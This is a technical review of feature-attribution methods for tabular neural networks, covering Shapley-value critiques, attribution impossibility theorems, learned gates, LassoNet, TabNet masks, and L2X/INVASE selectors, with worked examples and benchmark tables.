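Conditional Shapley values offer some protection because they depend only on realistic rows, as Frye and colleagues point out, but that protection depends on how accurately realistic rows are estimated. Comparing decisions between groups of real applicants is a simpler check. The disguised classifiers still discriminate on real rows, so the comparison shows the difference between groups whatever the explanation shows.

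### Irrelevant columns with large values

A different objection applies even when the columns are independent and the calculation is exact. Huang and Marques-Silva, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), call a column relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of columns whose values guarantee that prediction. They prove that an irrelevant column can have a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of 0.

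The switch outputs A when S is 0 and B when S is 1. It shows both cases if A, B and S are independent columns that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Row | Output | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Shapley value of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0, S = 0 | 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| A = 1, B = 1, S = 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |

In the upper row, the values of A and S guarantee the output, and B is irrelevant. B still gets a Shapley value of −0.125 because the calculation includes orders in which S is not yet known and B might determine the output. In the lower row, A and S again guarantee the output, so S is relevant, but its Shapley value is 0.

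In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva construct classifiers in which a column with no role in any explanation of a prediction has the largest absolute Shapley value. They respond to the objection that Shapley values and relevance measure different things by arguing that the mismatch can be extreme. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they also quote an influential earlier claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

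That claim is true of columns that the function ignores everywhere, but not of columns that are irrelevant in one row but used in others. A local Shapley value partly depends on how the network treats other rows, so a bank should not present it as proof that a column affected one applicant's decision. The proofs show that such errors are possible, but they don't establish how often the errors occur in trained networks.

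### What attributions cannot reveal about nearby changes

An applicant who receives an explanation may want to know which column to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients and SHAP cannot reliably identify that column. The theorems cover every method that is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each column, a column's score depends only on its own function.

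One column is enough to illustrate the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the applicant's value 2, and consider two networks:

f(x) = x/2 and g(x) = x − 2·relu(x − 1.5).

Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so by completeness the score is 1 in both cases. But a slight increase in x raises f and lowers g, so the applicant cannot learn from the score whether to raise or lower x. A score of 0 is just as uninformative. The network x − 2·relu(x − 1) outputs 0 at both points, although its slope at x = 2 is −1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

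The theorems treat the applicant's question as a statistical test in which a user reads the scores and decides, for example, whether the output rises or falls as a column increases. With random guessing, the rate of correct decisions when the output rises and the rate when it falls add up to 1. No rule that uses only the scores can guarantee a higher total for every network in the class.

This result assumes that the column takes a range of values around the row and that the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the row, as ReLU networks are. Linear models are not flexible enough, and attributions describe them correctly. The result concerns the worst network in the class, so a particular trained network may behave better. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures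 on average across polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets.

These theorems concern what a user can infer about nearby changes from a single method's scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* wrongly presents them as proof that methods must disagree with one another. A nonzero score from integrated gradients or interventional Shapley values still proves that the network depends on the column somewhere, because both methods give 0 to columns the network ignores.

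Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the effect of nearby changes to a column by running the model repeatedly with different values for that column. For example, a bank can enter several incomes for the same applicant and compare the predictions. The gradient is reliable for very small changes, but not for a change large enough to cross a bend in the model's function.

### Comparisons on tabular networks

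Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, compared these methods on plain networks trained on artificial tables. The label was the sum of a separate effect from each of 12 columns, plus noise. For each column, they correlated each method's scores with the column's true effects across 1,000 test rows, and repeated each setting 200 times.

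Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with mean baselines did almost as well as the Shapley-based methods, and all of them correlated highly with the true effects. Gradient times input was nearly as good for linear effects but much worse and less stable for nonlinear ones. Scaling columns by their maximum instead of standardising them made zero-baseline methods worse, as did coding categories as integers. Using a mean baseline corrected much of this. Plain gradients did badly throughout, even correlating negatively with the true effects for categorical columns, because they measure the output's sensitivity to a feature rather than the feature's contribution to the output.

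Koenen and Wright used a different test and got a different ranking. They trained networks on tables with 20 columns, only ten of which affected the label, and checked whether each row's ten highest absolute scores belonged to those columns. Plain gradients were nearly perfect for linear effects and for categorical columns. With a single mean baseline, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were clearly weaker, because an important column gets a low score whenever its value is close to the mean. DeepSHAP with the RevealCancel rule was the most reliable overall, and it also beat the general-purpose SHAP estimate.

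Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. Their tables had no correlated columns, which can make interventional and conditional values differ, and no interactions, which can make integrated gradients and Shapley values divide credit differently. As in any recovery test, some of the errors may come from the networks rather than the scores. For a real table with correlated columns, these results support using many background rows instead of one baseline, but they do not show that the resulting scores will be faithful.

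## Learned gates that weight each column

Gradient and Shapley methods require extra computation after training, whereas a user can rank the columns of a gated network just by sorting its gates. Some gates are the same for every row, such as the learned factors in RealMLP. Others come from a small additional network that computes new gates for each row. Later weights can undo the effect of either kind of gate, so a large gate does not always mean that the network relies on the column.

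### Gates shared by all rows

*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) starts from the idea of an on-off switch for each column. Gradient descent cannot adjust a switch that jumps between 0 and 1, so the method uses a noisy, continuous version:

zⱼ = max(0, min(1, μⱼ + εⱼ)).

Here μⱼ is a trained number that starts at 0.5, and εⱼ is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each training step works as follows:

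1. Draw new noise and compute all the gates.
2. Multiply each column by its gate and run the network.
3. Add the penalty λ Σ Φ(μⱼ/σ) to the prediction error, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
4. Adjust the network's weights and the values μⱼ by gradient descent.

Φ(μⱼ/σ) is the probability that gate j is above 0, so the penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates. With σ = 0.5, a gate with μ = 0.5 is open 84% of the time and one with μ = −1 is open 2% of the time. The noise also allows a gate that closed early in training to reopen on a random draw. Without noise, the gate would receive no gradient and stay closed.

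After training, the user drops the noise and sets each gate to μⱼ, clipped to the range 0 to 1. On artificial data, the gates all ended at 0 or 1. For data with a weak signal, the 2018 paper recommends stopping early and treating gates above a cutoff such as 0.5 as open. *GRAFT* (2026) uses these gates in a method for predicting survival times. It applies the same gates to every patient in a training batch and describes the result as population-level feature importance.

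LassoNet limits a column's weights instead of multiplying its values. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, add a direct linear connection from each column to the output, so the network computes

f(x) = Σ θⱼxⱼ + g(x),

where g is an ordinary multilayer network. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ Σ |θⱼ|, under the constraint that no first-layer weight on column j may exceed M·|θⱼ| in absolute value. If θⱼ is 0, all of that column's first-layer weights must also be 0, and the column drops out of the network entirely. With M = 0 only the linear part remains, which is the Lasso, a standard method for selecting columns in linear regression. A very large M gives an ordinary network. The default is 10.

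Training begins with all the columns and raises λ in small steps until none are left. The user can pick the set of columns that predicts best on held-out rows, or rank the columns by how long they stay in the model. Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 noise columns to the 13 columns in the Boston Housing data. Test error was lowest when the model kept 13 columns, 12 of them from the original data.

### Gates computed for each row

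A dataset-wide gate cannot express that a column matters for some rows only. Row-wise gates come from a small network that reads the row and outputs a number aⱼ for each column. A sigmoid gate converts each number separately:

αⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ)).

A softmax gate makes the columns compete, because its values always add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ).

The network then receives αⱼxⱼ instead of xⱼ. The gates for one row serve as a local score, and their average over many rows serves as a global one.

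*AFS* (Gui, Ge and Hu, 2019) uses gates of this kind to select features. One layer compresses the row into a shorter list of numbers. A separate small network for each column takes that list and produces two values, p for selecting the column and n for leaving it out. The gate is exp(p)/(exp(p) + exp(n)), which equals a sigmoid of p − n. Gui and colleagues avoided a softmax across columns because it gives most columns very small weights. A column's importance score is its average gate value over all rows.

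When there are too few rows to train the gates well, Gui and colleagues first train them to reproduce the scores of an older statistical method, then train the whole network as usual. This improved the accuracy of the selected columns on two small datasets. However, the final gates may still partly repeat the older method's ranking, which describes the data and not the network.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network for forecasting time series, weights whole vectors. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) describes the part that does this, the variable selection network:

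1. Convert every variable, numerical or categorical, into a vector of the same length.
2. Feed all the vectors together into a small network with a softmax at the end, which gives one weight per variable.
3. Process each variable's vector in a separate small network of its own.
4. Multiply each processed vector by its weight and add up the results.

For variables that change over time, it computes new weights at every time step. Applied papers use the weights directly as importance scores. For example, *A novel automatic wind power prediction framework* (2023) states that higher weights indicate more important variables.

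*Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) combines the two approaches. It uses the same kind of sparsity penalty as the 2018 method, but the probability that a gate is open depends on a chosen set of context columns. For example, a medical network could select different blood tests for different age groups.

### Why a large gate need not mean reliance

In the running example, the network computes f = X1 + X3 and ignores X2. Suppose it multiplies each column by a gate and then by a weight. For a given input, the output depends only on the product of each column's gate and weight, so different gates can give the same function.

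| | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network: gate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| First network: weight | 1.11 | 0 | 2 |
| Second network: gate | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second network: weight | 5 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Gate × weight, both networks | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Apart from rounding, the two networks make the same prediction for every row, and their permutation scores are 2, 0 and 2 for X1, X2 and X3. The first network's gates rank X2 last, as a faithful score should, but they also rank X1 well above X3. The second network's gates tie X2 with X3 for first place and rank X1 last. A user could not tell from the predictions or the accuracy which set of gates training had produced.

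A softmax does not prevent this. Gates of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 sum to 1, and with weights of 10, 0 and 10 they again give X1 + X3. Extra layers don't prevent it either, since the first layer can always divide its weights by the gates. *Support Recovery with Stochastic Gates* (2021), which studies these gates in linear models, explicitly treats them as a way to rewrite the model's coefficients.

The same problem arises when engineers remove unneeded parts from image networks. In *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) attach a scaling factor to each channel, a group of values that the network computes from the image, and delete the channels with small factors. They point out that these factors are normally meaningless as importance scores, because training can shrink a factor and enlarge the neighbouring weights to compensate. They therefore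 place each factor directly after a normalisation step, which cancels any change of scale in the weights before it. Standardising a table's columns has the same effect on the input side of a gate. However, the weights after the gate, which are the ones that matter in a tabular network, can still grow to offset a small gate value.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer also normalises each variable's vector before weighting it, which makes simple rescaling harder. But the later layers can ignore some directions in the combined vector, so a variable whose processed vector points in one of them can have a large weight without affecting the forecast.

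Row-wise gates have a second weakness, because a column can influence the output through the gates of other columns. Take the switch from the earlier sections, which outputs A when S is 0 and B when S is 1. A gated network can compute it as

f = (1 − S)·A + S·B,

where 1 − S is the gate on A, S is the gate on B, and the gate on S itself is 0 in every row. Sorting the average gates puts S last, yet S decides which column the network uses. A gate of exactly 0 therefore does not prove that the network ignores the column if the network that computes the gates can read it. AFS and the Temporal Fusion Transformer both compute each gate from all the columns.

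### Penalties and exact zeros

A penalty on the gates alone solves half of the problem. In the second network in the table, the gate on X2 can fall from 0.9 to 0 without changing the output, so even a small penalty should close it. But the penalty does not determine the relative sizes of the other gates, because halving a gate and doubling the weight after it reduces the penalty without changing the predictions.

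LassoNet has this weakness too, because it penalises only the linear connections. With M = 10, a network can give X1 a linear weight of 1 and compute X3 as

0.1·X3 + 0.9·relu(X3) − 0.9·relu(−X3).

The constraint allows this because the first-layer weights of 1 and −1 do not exceed 10 × 0.1. The linear weights are then 1 and 0.1, although the network relies equally on both columns. This version has a lower penalty than one with linear weights of 1 and 1. The selection of columns in a LassoNet model is therefore reliable information about the model, but the size of θⱼ is not.

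Penalising the squares of both the gates and the following weights works better, at least in a linear network whose gates are ordinary trained numbers. If the product of a gate and a weight must be c, the sum of their squares is smallest when both have absolute value √|c|. The gates for X1 + X3 are then 1, 0 and 1, and for X1 + 0.25·X3 they are 1, 0 and 0.5, which is the right order. This doesn't hold for gates that a separate network computes, because the penalty then applies to that network's weights rather than the gates.

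The noise in stochastic gates has a similar benefit. If a gate varies between 0 and 0.4 during training and the following weight is 5, the column's contribution varies between zero and twice its value, which makes the predictions worse. A gate with μ well above 1 almost always stays at 1, because the clipping removes the noise. Reducing the prediction error therefore tends to push the gates of useful columns up to 1, while the penalty pushes the others down to 0. The result is an unranked list of columns. For example, both gates can be 1 in a network that computes X1 + 0.1·X3.

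When all rows share the same gates, a gate of exactly zero proves that the network does not use the column, provided the column reaches the network only through that gate. Stochastic gates and LassoNet can produce exact zeros, but sigmoid and softmax gates cannot. Treating gates below a cutoff as closed does not give the same proof, because a column with a gate of 0.4, for example, still reaches the network.

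A gate value of zero does not show whether a column is informative. If X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.99, a sparsity penalty would push the network to keep only one of them, and small differences between training runs could decide which. The 2018 paper on stochastic gates acknowledges that when a column has exact copies, it is unclear which one a method should select.

### Gates against retraining in simulated EEG

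In October 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues compared row-wise gates with retraining ablation. They trained networks on simulated EEGs, which represent electrical activity recorded from the scalp. The EEGs came from the Jansen–Rit model, a standard simulation of a small column of brain cortex. The networks had to infer four of the model's parameters: the strength of the connections between neurons, the input to the cortical column, the speed of its responses and the strength of its inhibitory synapses. Because the data were simulated, the true values were known.

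Each input row held seven summary features of the signal at each of five electrodes. A small network averaged each feature across the electrodes and computed seven gates, each of which multiplied all five values of its feature. Deshmukh and colleagues trained networks with sigmoid gates, with softmax gates and without gates, using nine random seeds and 32,768 simulated recordings per seed. They did not penalize the gates.

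They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variance in the true parameters that the network explains, averaged over the four parameters. For the ablation, they removed one feature at a time, retrained the network from scratch and recorded the drop in R². A feature's gate score was its gate times the absolute value of the standardised feature, averaged over rows and electrodes.

| Feature | Drop in R² after retraining | Sigmoid gate score | Softmax gate score |
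|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 | 0.094 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 | 0.087 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 | 0.123 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 | 0.124 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 | 0.126 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 | 0.132 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 | 0.124 |

Removing total signal power hurt performance five times as much as removing any other feature, yet its gate score was the lowest with sigmoid gates and the second lowest with softmax gates. The rank correlation between gate score and the effect of removal, averaged over the seeds, was −0.61 for sigmoid gates and −0.56 for softmax gates. Scores from the two kinds of gate agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. Poor training does not explain the mismatch, since mean R² was 0.791 without gates, 0.792 with sigmoid gates and 0.761 with softmax gates.

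Deshmukh and colleagues checked whether a single feature produced the negative correlation. Without total signal power, the correlation was −0.41 for both kinds of gate. Without both signal power and dominant frequency, it was −0.30 for sigmoid gates and −0.33 for softmax gates. It stayed negative and statistically significant in every case.

They also repeated the comparison using the raw gates, without multiplying by the feature's absolute value. The correlations shrank to −0.30 and −0.21, so about half or more of the original effect came from that multiplication. A feature's average absolute value depends on the shape of its distribution. It is 0.80 for a standardised normal column but lower for one with a few extreme values, regardless of how the network uses the column. Signal power and kurtosis may well be columns of that kind, which would help to explain their low scores.

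### How far the EEG result goes

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that the gates did not recover the features' importance, but the training runs they report limit what this conclusion can mean. They report 90 runs, with nine seeds for each of ten conditions: three kinds of network with all the features, and seven networks each missing one feature. Removing each feature from all three kinds would have taken 216 runs, so they did the ablation for only one kind. They do not name it, but it was probably the one without gates, since they use a single set of ablation results as the standard for both kinds of gate.

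If so, the study compares the gates in one network with the effect of retraining another. Retraining without a column also measures the information that only that column provides, rather than how much the original network relies on it, so it can reverse a faithful ranking. Suppose a network computes X1 + 0.5·X3 on the example table, and the label is that sum plus noise. Shuffling gives X1 and X3 scores of 2 and 0.5, but retraining gives 0.19 and 0.25, because the retrained network can use X2 in place of X1.

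Something similar may have happened in the EEG study. Hjorth mobility measures the signal's average frequency, so it overlaps with dominant frequency. These two features had the highest sigmoid gate scores but small ablation effects. The gated networks may have relied heavily on both, while a retrained network could perform well with only one of them. The negative correlation does not rule this out.

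The result for signal power is much stronger. Networks trained without it reached an R² of only about 0.58, and a network with sigmoid gates that did not use it should not do much better. The actual networks reached 0.79, so they must have relied on signal power, and shuffling it would probably lower their R² by at least 0.2. A low gate score is therefore seriously misleading for this feature, even though the study does not establish the correct order of the other six.

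Rescaling could explain why a feature that the network needs gets a small gate, since the later layers could amplify it. Signal power could also have acted through the other features' gates, because the gate network received it as an input. But rescaling alone does not explain why the correlation was negative for all nine seeds. If the gates were arbitrary, some seeds should have given positive correlations. Training evidently produced a consistent pattern, and Deshmukh and colleagues leave its cause open.

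Permutation would test the gated networks directly. One test would shuffle a feature's values at all five electrodes together, feed the shuffled values to both the gate network and the main network, and measure the drop in R². A second would compute the gates from the original row and shuffle only the values they multiply. The difference between the two drops would indicate how much of the network's reliance on the feature passes through the gates. Features that describe frequency should also be shuffled as a block. Neither test needs retraining, whereas repeating the ablation with both kinds of gated network would take another 126 runs, or about seven hours on the laptop graphics card that Deshmukh and colleagues used.

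### Evidence from feature selection

Gates have a better record at choosing columns for prediction. The 2018 paper tested stochastic gates on artificial data with 500 columns, five of them informative, and only 450 training rows. The gates ranked the informative columns about as well as ensembles of decision trees and separated them from the noise better than every other method tested. Another test added 15 columns that were noisy mixtures of the five informative ones. Over a wide range of penalties, the gates selected only relevant columns and settled on exactly five. On breast cancer data with 221 columns, the gated network kept two columns and predicted the order of survival times slightly better than the same kind of network using all 221.

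These results do not contradict the EEG study, because both the gates and the tests were different. Stochastic gates are the same for every row, use noise and a sparsity penalty, and can reach exactly zero. The EEG gates had none of these properties. The stochastic gates were also tested only on separating useful columns from useless ones, while the EEG gates were tested on ranking seven features, at least six of which carried information of their own.

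The broadest comparison of selection methods for tabular networks, *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023), predates most tabular foundation models. The researchers added three kinds of columns to 12 real datasets: pure noise, noisy copies of real columns, and products of two real columns. Each method ranked all the columns. The researchers then kept as many of the top-ranked columns as the original table had, trained a new network on them and measured its accuracy.

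Cherepanova and colleagues also proposed Deep Lasso, which penalises gradients instead of gates. For each column, it takes the slope of the prediction error with respect to that column in every training row, squares the slopes, adds them up and takes the square root. The sum of these values over the columns is the penalty during training, and each column's value after training is its importance. Rescaling cannot distort this score, because the slope already contains the product of gate and weight. In the running example, both gated networks give X1 and X3 equal scores and X2 a score of zero. But the scores depend on the size of the errors, so a network that fitted every training row perfectly would give every column a score of zero.

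The table gives each method's average rank over the 12 datasets when three quarters of the columns were extra and the new network was a multilayer perceptron. Lower ranks are better. The comparison had nine entries, including one with no feature selection.

| Method | Noise columns | Noisy copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
| XGBoost | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
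| LassoNet | 4.75 | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| No selection | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |

Deep Lasso was clearly best when the extra columns were noisy copies or products, while tree ensembles did as well or better when they were pure noise. LassoNet ranked in the middle. Lemhadri and colleagues had found that LassoNet matched or beat the alternatives on all six of their datasets, but they compared it with only three other methods, none based on trees. Deep Lasso's lead also depended on which network used the selected columns. With a transformer and pure noise, random forests had an average rank of 1.75, compared with 3.66 for Deep Lasso.

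Like other tests that involve retraining, this benchmark shows whether a new network can use the chosen columns, not whether the scores describe the network that produced them. Cherepanova and colleagues did not include stochastic gates or permutation importance, so their results cannot show whether gates are better than permutation importance even for selecting columns.

Later work on row-wise gates has not filled this gap. Shaninah, Baraka and Mohd Noor (2024), in *Iterative Feature Exclusion Ranking for Deep Tabular Learning*, compute softmax gates in several passes, leaving out a different column each time, and average the results. Adding these gates to a plain network raised its accuracy on all four datasets, from 79.0% to 87.6% on student performance but by at most 1.5 percentage points on the others. They checked the ranking against GradientSHAP, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley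 values, which they treated as the ground truth. The gates agreed with it more closely than XGBoost's importance scores did. If the GradientSHAP values came from the gated network, as seems likely, the comparison favored the gates, because XGBoost's scores describe a different model. Shaninah and colleagues did not compare the gates with permutation importance or retraining.

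## Feature-selection masks in TabNet and related networks

Sigmoid and softmax gates give every column a nonzero weight. *TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2021) presented a network whose masks can set a column's weight to exactly zero. The network processes each row in several steps, typically three to ten, each with its own mask. On the Adult census data, for example, one step might use mainly columns about a person's job and another columns about investments. Users can inspect the masks step by step or combine them into one score per column.

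### One step of TabNet

Each step i works as follows:

1. A small network takes a vector a[i−1] from the previous step and computes one number for each column.
2. It multiplies each number by a prior, which depends on how much earlier steps have already used that column.
3. A function called sparsemax turns the results into a mask M[i], whose entries add up to 1.
4. The network multiplies the row by the mask.
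5. A larger network, the feature transformer, processes the masked row. It produces a vector d[i] for the prediction and a vector a[i] for choosing the next mask.

After the last step, the network sets the negative entries of every d[i] to zero, sums the vectors and applies a final linear layer to get the output.

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every number and replaces negative results with zero. The threshold makes the results add up to 1. For the numbers 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.5, so the mask is (0.7, 0.3, 0). A softmax of the same numbers gives about (0.50, 0.33, 0.17).

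The prior is

P[i] = (γ − M[1]) · (γ − M[2]) · … · (γ − M[i]),

where γ is a setting between 1 and 2. With γ = 1.5, the mask (0.7, 0.3, 0) gives the priors 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Suppose the small network then computes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 for X1, X2 and X3. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2, and sparsemax turns these into the mask (0, 0.2, 0.8). X1 and X2 had the same number before the prior, so X1 gets zero in the second step only because the first step used it heavily.

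With γ = 1, TabNet can still use a feature in more than one step, because a mask of 0.7 leaves a prior of 0.3, although Arık and Pfister say that this setting forces the network to use each feature in only one step. A small prior can even favor reuse. If a feature's score before normalization is negative, multiplying it by a small prior moves it closer to zero, which raises it relative to the others.

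### The aggregate score

To combine the masks, Arık and Pfister weight each step by the size of its output. The step weight η[i] is the sum of the positive entries of d[i], and the score of column j in one row is

score(j) = Σᵢ η[i] · Mⱼ[i] / Σₖ Σᵢ η[i] · Mₖ[i].

If the two masks above have step weights of 3 and 1, the calculation is:

| | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mask × 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
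| Second mask × 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Score (sum divided by 4) | 0.525 | 0.275 | 0.2 |

Averaging these scores over many rows gives a global ranking.

The step weights can change how the columns rank. *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* (Wa, Lu and Wang, 2023) gives a formula for TabNet's feature importance that adds up the masks without step weights. In the example, that formula would give X1, X2 and X3 shares of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.4, which moves X3 from last place to first.

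### What a zero in the mask means

Arık and Pfister write that a feature with a mask of zero "should have no contribution to the decision". This is true of step 4, where the feature transformer receives a zero whatever the feature's value, but not of the whole network, because the feature can also affect the choice of mask.

The first mask has no earlier step to supply the vector a[0] it needs. In the architecture diagram, a feature transformer before the first step computes a[0] from the unmasked row. Two published implementations do the same. In *tab network*, an R version, a block called the initial splitter processes the full row and passes part of its output to the first mask. In PyTorch Frame's *Source code for torch_frame.nn.models.tabnet*, the first feature transformer does this.

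Every column can therefore influence the first mask, and through it everything that follows, just as a column can act through the gates of other columns. A one-step TabNet can compute the switch from the earlier sections by putting the whole mask on A when S is 0 and on B when S is 1, which leaves the mask on S at zero in every row.

A zero in a TabNet mask proves only that the column's value did not enter that step's calculation after the network chose the mask. PyTorch Frame's masks don't offer even this guarantee, because they contain no exact zeros. It replaces sparsemax with softmax, which a comment in the code describes as performing better. Its masks also weight individual inputs rather than whole columns, so users have to add up several entries to get one column's weight.

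A large mask value is also inconclusive evidence that a feature is important. Even in a linear step, the output depends on the product of the mask and the step's own weight for that feature, as it does with gates. The mask alone therefore doesn't measure the feature's importance, although Arık and Pfister argue that it would correspond to importance if the step's processing were linear.

### What the step weight leaves out

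A separate problem is that the step weight ignores the final linear layer's weights. The R code calculates each step's weight by adding up the positive entries of that step's output.

Suppose d[i] has two entries. The first step produces (3, 0) and the second produces (0, 1), so their step weights are 3 and 1, as in the table. If the final layer multiplies the first entry by 0.1 and the second by 10, the first step adds 0.3 to the output and the second adds 10. Using these contributions as step weights would give X1, X2 and X3 scores of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.78. The published formula gives them 0.525, 0.275 and 0.2, which ranks the features in the opposite order.

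The step weight also doesn't account for the signs of the final weights. A step that produces (1.5, 1.5) has a step weight of 3, but it adds nothing to the output if the final weights are 1 and −1. A step can also produce the same positive values for every row, because the normalisation inside the feature transformer includes learned constants. Such a step only shifts all predictions by a fixed amount, yet the columns in its mask still get credit.

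In a multiclass network, the final layer has separate weights for each class, but a feature's aggregate score is the same for every class. The score therefore can't show, for example, that age makes one class more likely and another less likely.

A simple fix for this problem is to weight each step by the absolute value of its contribution to the output for a given class. Software can compute this contribution exactly because the network adds up the steps' outputs before a linear layer. This score would still miss columns that affect the output only through the choice of mask.

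### How L2X and INVASE select columns

TabNet learns to select columns and to predict from them at the same time. L2X and INVASE also do this, but with separate networks. A selector network takes the whole row and selects which columns to pass to a predictor network, which predicts the label from those columns alone. The two networks train together to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

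L2X and INVASE differ in how their selectors choose columns. The L2X selector picks a fixed number of columns, k. It makes k random draws from a smooth approximation of picking one column at a time, and a column's weight is its largest value over the draws. The smooth approximation allows the selector to be trained by ordinary gradient descent. INVASE gives each column its own probability of being shown to the predictor and decides about each column independently. Its training objective includes a penalty for every column shown. Because each column is either shown or hidden, the training signal is noisy, so INVASE uses a third network, which receives all the columns, to provide a baseline that reduces the noise.

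Once trained, either selector explains a new row in a single pass, whereas KernelSHAP may need hundreds of thousands of predictions. But Jethani and colleagues found that the selector can encode the prediction in its choice of columns.

### Encoding the answer in the selection

Suppose the label is 1 when X1 is positive and 0 otherwise, and the table also has two columns of pure noise, A and B. A selector can pass only A to the predictor when X1 is positive and only B otherwise. The predictor can then ignore the values and predict the class perfectly from which column it receives. A and B get all the credit and X1 gets none, although shuffling X1 before the selector receives the row would reduce accuracy to 50%.

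INVASE's penalty on the number of columns shown makes the problem worse. A selector that shows X1 in every row uses one column per row. A selector that shows A when X1 is positive and nothing otherwise uses only half a column per row on average if the classes are equally common. Training with the penalty therefore favors encoding the label in the selection over showing the column that determines it. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the columns determine the label exactly and there are no more classes than columns, the best solution shows at most one column per row.

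L2X has no such penalty, but its fixed limit of k features can have the same effect. Suppose that, in the running example, k is 1 and the label is 1 when X1 + X3 is positive. The predictor can reach 75% accuracy if L2X always shows it X1, and 100% if the choice of which feature to show encodes the label.

A selector can encode a prediction in its choice of columns even when the columns only partly determine the label. With ten columns, it has 1,024 possible selections, and each can stand for a different probability of the label. On wide tables, the predictor may be able to use the selection alone, without the values.

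Codes can also leave out only part of the explanation. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, makes cardiac imaging the informative test, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which test to show the doctor without showing the level itself.

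TabNet's design allows such codes because its first mask depends on the whole row. Arık and Pfister penalize the entropy of the masks, which is lowest when all the weight is on one column. A mask entirely on A is just as sparse as a mask entirely on X1, so the code incurs no extra penalty. This does not show that TabNet usually learns such codes.

### Remedies for encoding

REAL-X and EVAL-X counter such codes with a predictor trained on randomly hidden columns. In the example with two noise columns, A is the only visible column equally often for both classes during training, so the predictor gives each class a probability of 50% when only A is shown. Showing A therefore doesn't improve the prediction, and the selector in REAL-X has to show X1 instead. EVAL-X would score the code at 50% accuracy.

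This breaks codes that rely on which columns are visible, but a selector can still choose misleading values. Suppose a patient has two medical tests, each correct 70% of the time and independent of the other once the diagnosis is known. The selector can infer the diagnosis from the rest of the row but may show only one column. If it shows a correct test whenever there is one, the predictor is right 91% of the time, which is the chance that at least one test is correct. Choosing between the tests without using the diagnosis would give at most 70%. EVAL-X would also report 91%, because it scores each visible value as if the selector's choice had not depended on what that value indicates.

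The later definition of leakage by Oosterhuis and colleagues does rule this out, because the choice of which values to show depends on the hidden diagnosis as well as the values shown. Choosing values this way may also explain the leakage they found in REAL-X.

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) addresses both encoding and unrealistic inputs. It reconstructs a full sample from the selected features before classifying it, so the classifier doesn't receive masked rows.

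L2X and INVASE are useful for proposing small sets of predictive columns, provided that those columns are then tested with an independent model. Their selections are poor evidence of what an existing network relies on, because both methods train their own predictor.

### TabNet on synthetic data

Arık and Pfister trained TabNet on six synthetic datasets, Syn1 to Syn6, with 10,000 training examples each. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on new examples. The row for the true columns shows results for a network that received only the columns that matter for at least some examples in the dataset.

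| Network | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All columns | 0.578 | 0.789 | 0.854 | 0.558 | 0.662 | 0.692 |
| True columns only | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| L2X | 0.498 | 0.823 | 0.862 | 0.678 | 0.709 | 0.827 |
| INVASE | 0.690 | 0.877 | 0.902 | 0.787 | 0.784 | 0.877 |
| TabNet | 0.682 | 0.892 | 0.897 | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.878 |

TabNet did about as well as the network given only the true columns, and much better than an ordinary network given all eleven. It had evidently learned to ignore most of the noise, which makes a recovery test meaningful. But these figures measure only the accuracy of the predictions, and a network whose masks encode the answer could be just as accurate.

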